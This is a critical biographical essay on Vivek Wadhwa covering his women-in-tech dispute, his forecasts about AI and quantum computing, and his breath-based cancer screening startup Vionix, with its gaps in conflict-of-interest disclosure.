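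That December, Twitter appointed its first female director, Marjorie Scardino. Wadhwa welcomed the appointment in The Washington Post and asked for more. His criticism may have helped, but the Times story had already embarrassed the company just before its share sale, so it is impossible to say how much he contributed.

Wadhwa and the journalist Farai Chideya published *Innovating Women* in September 2014. It combined research with contributions from hundreds of women about their careers and the discrimination they had faced. Wadhwa and Chideya argued that executives had to change their own companies, not just donate to groups such as Girls Who Code. Wadhwa also concluded from surveys and interviews with more than 1,000 women that first-time female founders needed encouragement, support and mentors.

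He had anticipated the objection, and recalled in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, that he had asked himself, "Who is a guy to tell women how to solve their problems?" His wife suggested getting women to help, so he raised money from the public and asked women to contribute to the book.

The Geek Feminism wiki collected complaints from critics who were still suspicious, including the programmer Randi Harper, who objected that the proceeds were going to Singularity University, a for-profit organisation where Wadhwa worked. Wadhwa said he had put about $40,000 of his own money into the research, and that the publisher had to pay all proceeds to a charitable foundation, for a fund to teach women about technology and support their startups. So there is no good evidence that he made money from the book. But Harper's narrower point about Singularity University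 was fair, because the teaching would take place there and it employed him.

### The dispute of 2015

In late January 2015, Newsweek ran a cover story by Nina Burleigh about sexism in Silicon Valley. Critics found the cover offensive, while Burleigh defended it as a picture of disgusting behavior (Tam, 2015, *Artist behind Newsweek cover*). A separate dispute began over Wadhwa, whom Burleigh had cited as saying that shaky self-confidence was one of the main things holding women back.

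Amelia Greenhall, a designer who ran an organisation for women in technology, responded with a blog post called "Quiet, Ladies. @wadhwa is speaking now". Gizmodo's *Why Did WNYC Delete Its Podcast on the Male “Expert” on Women in Tech?* quoted her as saying that he had made himself "the unwanted spokesman for women in tech" and kept qualified women from being heard. This argument could apply even if he was sincere and right, because a reporter may have room for only one or two experts, and each time he fills a place, a woman with direct experience may lose it. The reporter then finds his name in the last article and calls him again. She wanted him to send reporters to women instead.

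Greenhall also brought up Wadhwa's remark at a January 2014 conference that companies should hire women as leaders and not as "token floozies". He was arguing for women, but "floozies" is an insult. He later said that he was unfamiliar with English slang, hadn't known what the word meant and had apologised on the spot. He made things worse with his public reply to Mary Trigiani, a consultant who had criticised the remark. Greenhall said the reply belittled her for having "personal difficulties".

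On 6 February 2015 the New York public radio station WNYC released "Quiet, Wadhwa", an episode of its podcast TLDR in which the host, Meredith Haggerty, interviewed Greenhall. They discussed Wadhwa's habit of sending critics private messages on Twitter and compared it to a hand on the knee. The blog post *A failure to communicate* (2015) faulted the program for dwelling on whether he seemed creepy and for leaving out the context of the "floozies" remark.

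WNYC took the episode down on 11 February, at first without giving a reason. In *TLDR*, a discussion thread started by bq (2015), listeners followed the changes to the station's notice and guessed that Wadhwa's lawyers were behind the removal. Wadhwa told Gizmodo that he had made no legal threat and had asked the station to put the episode back. Two days after the removal, WNYC explained in *Episode 45* (2015) that "we failed a basic test of fairness: we did not invite him to comment."

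WNYC declined to publish a written response from Wadhwa, so he published a point-by-point reply in VentureBeat. It must have first appeared between 11 and 16 February 2015, although his website dates it 14 April. In the reply he writes that WNYC removed the podcast "Wednesday", which was 11 February, and Reagle noted the reply in a 16 February update to *Wadhwa and Geek Feminism*.

In his reply, Wadhwa answered the claims about money and credit well. He said he had never accepted a fee for speaking about diversity, only part of an airfare and a hotel room once, and that he asked companies to donate to women's groups instead. He had written more than 75 articles on the subject since 2006, whereas the podcast had mentioned "two articles". He said he regularly referred journalists to women and had sent Burleigh to Heidi Roizen, who appeared in the Newsweek story.

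He was less consistent about the private messages. In the reply, he said he had had only one such conversation with a woman, the software engineer Kelly Ellis, whom he invited to visit him at Stanford because he felt bad and wanted to learn more. In a column for WRAL TechWire later that month, he wrote that he messaged both men and women "in situations like this" because people were more civil in private. Neither account suggests harassment, but the second suggests the messaging was more of a habit than the first had implied.

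WNYC broadcast a follow-up on 19 February, using about half of Haggerty's 28-minute interview with Wadhwa. When she apologised for not having called him earlier, he asked whether that was the only apology he was getting. Gizmodo's *WNYC Says Why It Deleted Its Controversial Podcast on Women in Tech* quotes him as saying that the women who thought he was crowding them out "don't understand how journalism works". He said he gave four or five interviews a week, usually asked not to be quoted, and appeared in an article on the subject about once every two weeks. He added that journalists sometimes came back and insisted on having a male voice.

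This was his best answer to Greenhall. If an editor has already decided to quote a man, Wadhwa doesn't take a woman's place by accepting, and the complaint should go to the editor. But an article every two weeks is still about 26 a year, and he didn't claim that all those journalists had specifically wanted a man.

Most listeners who wrote about the interview commented more on his manner than on his arguments. Gawker's *Vivek Wadhwa Makes Great Case Against Vivek Wadhwa on WNYC* accepted that he hadn't profited from the cause and sometimes recommended women to reporters, but pointed out that he had talked over the host after being accused of talking over women. Wadhwa blamed the editing and said it was wrong to assign the interview to the same journalist, who had invited her followers to "laugh at a man" when she promoted the first episode. He also admitted that he should have stayed calm.

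On 23 February he published *Why I am stepping out of the debate on women in technology* in The Washington Post. He complained that the debate had become toxic, but he also conceded much of what Greenhall had asked for. He wrote that he might have fought these battles "for too long" and that women who had lived through the discrimination "deserve the air time".

Elias Bizannes, an entrepreneur who knew him, wrote in *What Vivek Wadhwa taught us* (2015) that Wadhwa had damaged his own credibility by fighting his critics instead of listening, and that he kept returning to the subject whenever somebody praised him on it. Bizannes was not neutral, since Trigiani sat on the board of one of his companies and commented on a draft. In print, at least, Wadhwa mostly kept his word. His own list of columns about discrimination has only a handful of entries after that February, and none except the misdated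 reply has women in technology as its stated subject.

In September 2015 the Financial Times (2015) included him in a list of ten men whose support for women it considered worth copying. It cited the book, his criticism of Twitter and his call for venture capital firms to publish figures on the women they fund. It mentioned the dispute but disagreed with those who thought it wrong to honor men for this work.

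## What has he argued about AI, and what is he building with it?

### Three questions for a driverless car

Wadhwa set out his general view of AI in *The Driver in the Driverless Car*, first published in 2017. The second edition (Wadhwa and Salkever, 2019) describes one possible future like Star Trek, where technology meets everyone's needs and people devote themselves to learning, and another like Mad Max, where civilisation destroys itself. To reach the better future, Wadhwa and Salkever want people to ask whether each new technology can benefit everyone equally, whether its rewards outweigh its risks, and whether it makes people more autonomous or more dependent. Wadhwa had already posed these questions in the World Economic Forum's *Technology could be the best or worst thing that happened to inequality* (2016).

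The book opens with a small Google car that he saw crossing an intersection in Mountain View with nobody in the driver's seat. In a 2017 Carnegie Council interview, *The Driver in the Driverless Car with Vivek Wadhwa*, he said such cars would make transport almost free, and that India needed them more than the United States did because so many people die on its roads. But he and Salkever also expected the cars to eliminate the jobs of millions of people who drive for a living.

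Driverless cars may drive better than people on highways, but software faults will kill some passengers, and a programmer has to decide in advance whether a car should go off a cliff to spare a busload of children. Wadhwa thought manufacturers should be liable for crashes. Driverless cars also give more autonomy to people who can't drive, though they take control away from those who can.

The questions help a reader see what is at stake, but they don't produce a decision. The book's introduction has no rule for weighing a truck driver's job against a life saved on the road. Wadhwa acknowledged this when he told his interviewer, "I don't have the solutions".

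Wadhwa was too optimistic about how soon self-driving cars would arrive. In 2017 he expected fully autonomous cars within two to four years, but in 2021 driverless taxis were still confined to a few small areas. He had become more cautious by 2021. His website lists a column called "Why it may be time to put self-driving cars in the slow lane", dated 26 March 2018, eight days after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

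In the same interview he predicted that machines would do much of the work of lawyers and doctors. He thought AI judges might treat people of different races more evenly than human judges do, but warned that AI "is not moral" and can't tell right from wrong. He called Silicon Valley's version of a universal basic income socialism, but thought something like it would be necessary because people who lost their jobs would still need an income.

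### Chatbots and quantum computers

A few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Wadhwa, Salkever and Amla (2022), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots*, called chatbots the most significant breakthrough of the year and complained that they had no guardrails. Wadhwa's son had asked a version of OpenAI's software for interesting details about the family. The answer described a Microsoft executive Wadhwa had never met as his wife, and included three invented children with jobs and degrees. When Wadhwa asked the same question, the answer described a different wife and two children.

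This misinformation probably had no source, though Wadhwa wondered where the software had gathered it. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. If it has learned little about a man's family, it can still produce the sort of names, employers and universities that appear in biographies of Indian-American technology executives. The program also chooses among likely words partly at random, so a second attempt can name a different wife.

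He had better grounds for calling the systems a "black box". A network's designers can see all its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, but don't know what most of them contribute to an answer. He and his co-authors expected further harm from job losses in data entry, customer service, manufacturing and transport. They asked for "strong guardrails and tight regulations" but proposed no specific rules. Near the end, Wadhwa disclosed that ChatGPT had written more than 70% of the article from his notes and queries. This supported his point about jobs in journalism, but it was odd to rely on software he considered unreliable.

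Wadhwa had also warned about quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines. He and Mauritz Kop, a legal scholar at Stanford, wrote *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence* for Foreign Policy in August 2022. In a reply, The Next Web (2022) agreed that quantum computing threatened humanity but disagreed about why.

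The clearest danger is to encryption. Much of it relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a very large number. Ordinary computers can't do this in any useful time for the sizes now in use, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could. Nobody had built one when Kop and Wadhwa returned to the subject in *How to prevent quantum-A.I. hybrids from taking over the world* (2023). They wrote that general-purpose quantum computers were several years away, but that companies were already selling hybrids that imitate some quantum effects on ordinary hardware.

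Their remedy, which came from a research group led from Stanford, was for developers to try to anticipate harm, include the public, examine their own assumptions and respond to what they learn. Kop and Wadhwa acknowledged the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators at first know too little about a technology to write good rules, but by the time they know enough, it is too widespread to change easily. The advice is sensible but general, and they never explained how a quantum-AI hybrid would take over, despite the headline.

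### An open model from India

His most detailed proposal about AI came that September. In *Silicon Valley’s elites can’t be trusted with the future of AI*, Wadhwa and Gupta (2023) argued that people such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, should not lead AI development because they are driven by profit and know little about the rest of the world. His co-author, the entrepreneur Vinita Gupta, was the first woman of Indian origin to take a company public in the United States.

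Wadhwa and Gupta began with a remark by Altman, which they summarised as saying that India was not capable of building a ChatGPT. They dated it to January 2023, but Altman made it in Delhi that June. Asked whether a small team with $10 million could compete with OpenAI, he said it was hopeless but that they should try anyway. His answer was arrogant, but it was more about money than about Indians.

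They wanted India to build a large language model using only public-domain data or data whose owners had given permission. The developers would give less weight to social media, much of which is toxic, and include a wider range of world views. They would also make the system completely transparent. Since a single training run cost tens of millions of dollars, India would also build a huge AI computing center and offer it at cost to startups and researchers everywhere. They compared the center to large telescopes, whose owners keep a small share of the observing time and give the rest to astronomers around the world.

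The computing center was the more practical half, because a university can't study or improve a large model without machines to run it, even if the code is free. India's government took a similar approach in March 2024, when it approved a program worth about $1.25 billion that included subsidised computing for Indian startups and researchers. The open models came from elsewhere, and the best in late 2026 are Chinese.

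Complete transparency was much harder than Wadhwa and Gupta suggested. If a developer publishes a model's training data, code and parameters, outsiders can check the data for bias or theft, but they still can't tell from this why the model gives a particular answer. Nine months after Wadhwa had described neural networks as a black box, he and Gupta wrote that it had become "largely possible" to see how they work inside. Three years later, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to explain networks fully. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account had proven difficult, though partial methods were already useful for monitoring.

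### The forecast that language models would stall

In *The next wave of AI won't be driven by LLMs* (October 2024), Wadhwa told investors that large language models were reaching their limits and compared the investors to lemmings. He started from a new Apple paper that he didn't name. The date and description fit *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Apple's researchers altered school arithmetic problems to see whether models could still solve them. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of those from the last day are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis.

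Wadhwa concluded from this, and from the views of the psychologist Gary Marcus, that the models only recognise patterns and lack "true reasoning skills". He thought that making them larger or training them on more data would not help. He compared their development to an S-curve, a common picture of technological progress in which slow early gains are followed by rapid improvement and then a plateau. He thought language models were near the top of their curve and that the next curve would probably be that of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with software that follows explicit logical rules. He also expected progress from smaller, cheaper models and from systems that keep better track of context.

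The main forecast was wrong. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's model. AI also improved quickly at ordinary work. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), introduced by Mazeika and colleagues, tests AI systems on real freelance projects. At its introduction, the best system did 2.5% of the projects at least as well as a professional. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

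An S-curve is a poor forecasting tool because nobody can see where the top is until progress has stopped. Wadhwa also overlooked a way around the limit he described. Five weeks before his column, OpenAI had released o1-preview, a language model trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Much of the later improvement came from this kind of training and from giving models tools. He therefore had some reason to doubt that size alone would be enough, but he was wrong to treat that as a limit on language models in general.

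Some of his other predictions were more accurate. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step by fixed logical rules, so Claude's success came partly from the combination of neural networks and symbolic logic that he recommended. But the neural network was a language model, a technology he had expected investors to abandon. He was right that models would become much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of scoring 75% on a hard science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Models also still get facts wrong. Before the American elections of November 2026, NPR reported that seven chatbots had given wrong or outdated answers to 14% of questions about how to vote.

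His advice to investors is harder to judge. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, so investors who stayed away from them in October 2024 missed a large gain. But Wadhwa was warning against "me-too investments", and some of those did fail. Character.AI, a chatbot company once worth more than $1 billion, went bankrupt in October 2026, though lawsuits over the deaths of young users had also hurt it.

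### A farewell and a warning

Wadhwa ended his ten years as a columnist for Dialogue in 2026 with a very different account of what AI could do. In *I’m saying farewell. AI is getting started*, he wrote about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had revealed that spring. It had found thousands of security holes in software, including major operating systems, and could link several flaws into a working attack much faster than a person could.

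He worried most about the speed of AI attacks. Criminals used to depend on somebody clicking a malicious link, but he argued that AI can now explore a network, break in and stay there as one continuous process, before defenders have time to react. He thought India was especially exposed because its businesses and officials exchange sensitive information on WhatsApp, which Meta owns. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't normally read them, but the encryption doesn't help if an attacker takes over the phone.

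His other concern was that a few companies in Silicon Valley control technology that affects the military balance between countries, and he thought the Pentagon was right to be uneasy about Anthropic. He and Gupta had made a similar complaint about concentrated power in 2023, but this time he proposed no public alternative. He advised readers to be inventive, industrious, ethical and above all vigilant. He didn't mention that less than two years earlier he had expected models of this kind to stall.

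He wrote that when he began the column in 2016, "nothing worthy of the name" artificial intelligence existed. This is defensible if AI means systems like those of 2026, and it fits his 2022 article with Kop, which called AI "crude technologies masquerading as such". But it does not fit what he was telling readers at the time. In October 2016 he wrote in The Washington Post about robots replacing soldiers, and in December about Stephen Hawking's warnings. His book has a chapter called "The Amazing and Scary Rise of Artificial Intelligence". The farewell column makes it more likely that his alarm was early than that the technology was already worth fearing.

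### Open models and the people who misuse them

The attacks he warned about have become more common, and they are relevant to his case for open models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

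A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off customers. Once it publishes the parameters, it can't take them back, and anyone can copy them, run them in private and train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Wadhwa and Gupta had considered this in 2023 and answered that "the AI cat is already out of the bag", since Meta's Llama models were circulating freely. They argued that restrictions would only hold back honest users, while openness would let more good researchers work on safety and on defenses against criminals and hostile states.

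The British report partly supports them. Attackers also obtained closed models, so banning open ones would not have stopped them, and the agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Open models also help defenders, especially in countries such as India, where many organisations can't afford the best commercial systems. But the argument that the cat is out of the bag applies only to models that are already public. The release of Llama did not give anyone a system like Claude Mythos, and the developer of such a system can still choose whether to publish it. Wadhwa's farewell column is a good argument for choosing carefully.

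### Vionix Biosciences

Wadhwa is now trying to build with AI himself through his company, Vionix Biosciences, which set out to make a device that could detect cancer from a person's breath. He said he was doing the work because his wife had died of cancer. Bloomberg first reported on the company in a story by Sarah McBride, which NDTV's *Vivek Wadhwa News* dates to 4 October 2023. According to Mint's *Vivek Wadhwa's new venture aims to use breath to detect cancer* (2023), he had spent about $500,000 of his own money and planned to spend as much again, partly from his retirement savings. He hoped to have a working prototype by the end of 2024.

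The company's founding date is uncertain. StartupIntros' database entry *Vionix Biosciences* lists its incorporation as May 2025, but Mint called it "Vionix Biosciences Inc." in October 2023. The later date could refer to a reorganisation or be a mistake.

The device uses cold plasma, a gas in which an electric field has knocked electrons loose from some of the atoms. The electrons move very fast while the gas as a whole stays fairly cool. In plasma spectroscopy, a sample such as breath enters the gas, and the electrons hit the sample's molecules, breaking some apart and giving others extra energy. The molecules and fragments release that energy as light, each at its own wavelengths. A spectrometer measures the brightness at each wavelength, which gives a pattern for the whole sample.

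A breath sample contains hundreds of substances whose patterns overlap, so researchers use machine learning to analyze it. They collect samples from people with and without a disease and train a program to find differences between the two sets of patterns. The program then estimates which group a new sample resembles. The Tatva's *Soon cancer detection could be possible through breath analysis* reported that Vionix planned to start with breath and then move on to blood, urine and saliva.

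Such a program can easily learn the wrong thing. If the cancer samples come from one hospital and the healthy ones from another, it may pick up differences in the air, the patients' food or the equipment. The developers have to test it on new patients in new places to find out. Screening is also difficult because most people don't have the disease. Suppose 10,000 people take a test that is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and 50 of them have cancer:

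- The test finds 45 of the 50 cancers.
- It also gives a false alarm to 995 of the 9,950 healthy people.
- Only 45 of the 1,040 people with a positive result, about 4%, have cancer.

These numbers are invented, but any cancer screening test has the same problem. Tuberculosis may be an easier target if doctors test people who already have symptoms. If 2,000 of the 10,000 have tuberculosis, the same test gives 1,800 correct positives and 800 false ones, so 69% of people who test positive have the disease.

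Asaf Zviran, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, has mentioned both uses. In an announcement reprinted in OncoDaily's *Next generation AI-powered spectral proteomics is coming*, he described a need for tests that take less than an hour and cost less than $50, for conditions from tuberculosis to cancer. The South China Morning Post's *Detecting cancer through breath?* reported that Vionix had advisers from Harvard Medical School, the Mayo Clinic and Massachusetts General Hospital. It also contrasted Wadhwa, who it said was starting small, with Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos promised far more than it could do.

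He has sounded less modest since. In a video interview at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS), a public hospital and medical school in Delhi, he said that AIIMS and the engineering university IIT Madras had achieved in less than a year what the United States could not. StratNews Global's *Will India Bring the Revolution in Cancer Detection?* summarises the interview and mentions support from the Indian government, but gives no results. Press coverage of Vionix reports no registered clinical trial, peer-reviewed study or outside investment. A registered trial or published study could exist without reaching the news, but there is no good reason to believe that the company's test works until it publishes data on how often the test is right.

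### What he told readers about his interests

Wadhwa often praised Indian health care in the same years, especially Karkinos Healthcare, which was building a cancer treatment network. He disclosed his connection to the company in February 2023, writing in his Fortune column *I lost my wife to cancer in 2019* that the founders had asked him to work with them. Karkinos republished the column with the byline "Scientific Advisor". He also disclosed an investment in Plasma Water Solutions, a company founded in Chile that uses plasma to treat water for farms. StartupIntros says Vionix licensed its plasma process from a Chilean group, so the two companies may be connected. He didn't mention Vionix, although Bloomberg reports that he had been working on the breath project for years.

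He was less careful about disclosure that summer. In *By working together, the U.S. and India can defeat cancer*, Wadhwa (2023) wrote that Karkinos was building the most advanced cancer care network in the world. He referred to his earlier column, but neither the article nor its author note mentioned that he had advised the company. It is unclear whether Karkinos paid him or whether he was still advising it by then, but readers should have been told about the connection. His praise also looks less justified now, since Karkinos went through insolvency proceedings and Reliance Industries bought it in December 2024 for about $44 million.

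The September 2023 column with Gupta similarly praised India's cancer care, again without a disclosure. It appeared a month before the first report on Vionix. In October 2024, when Wadhwa advised investors on which kinds of AI to back, Fortune still described him only as an academic, entrepreneur and author. New India Abroad, a news site for Indians overseas, does identify him as the chief executive of Vionix in its author profile.
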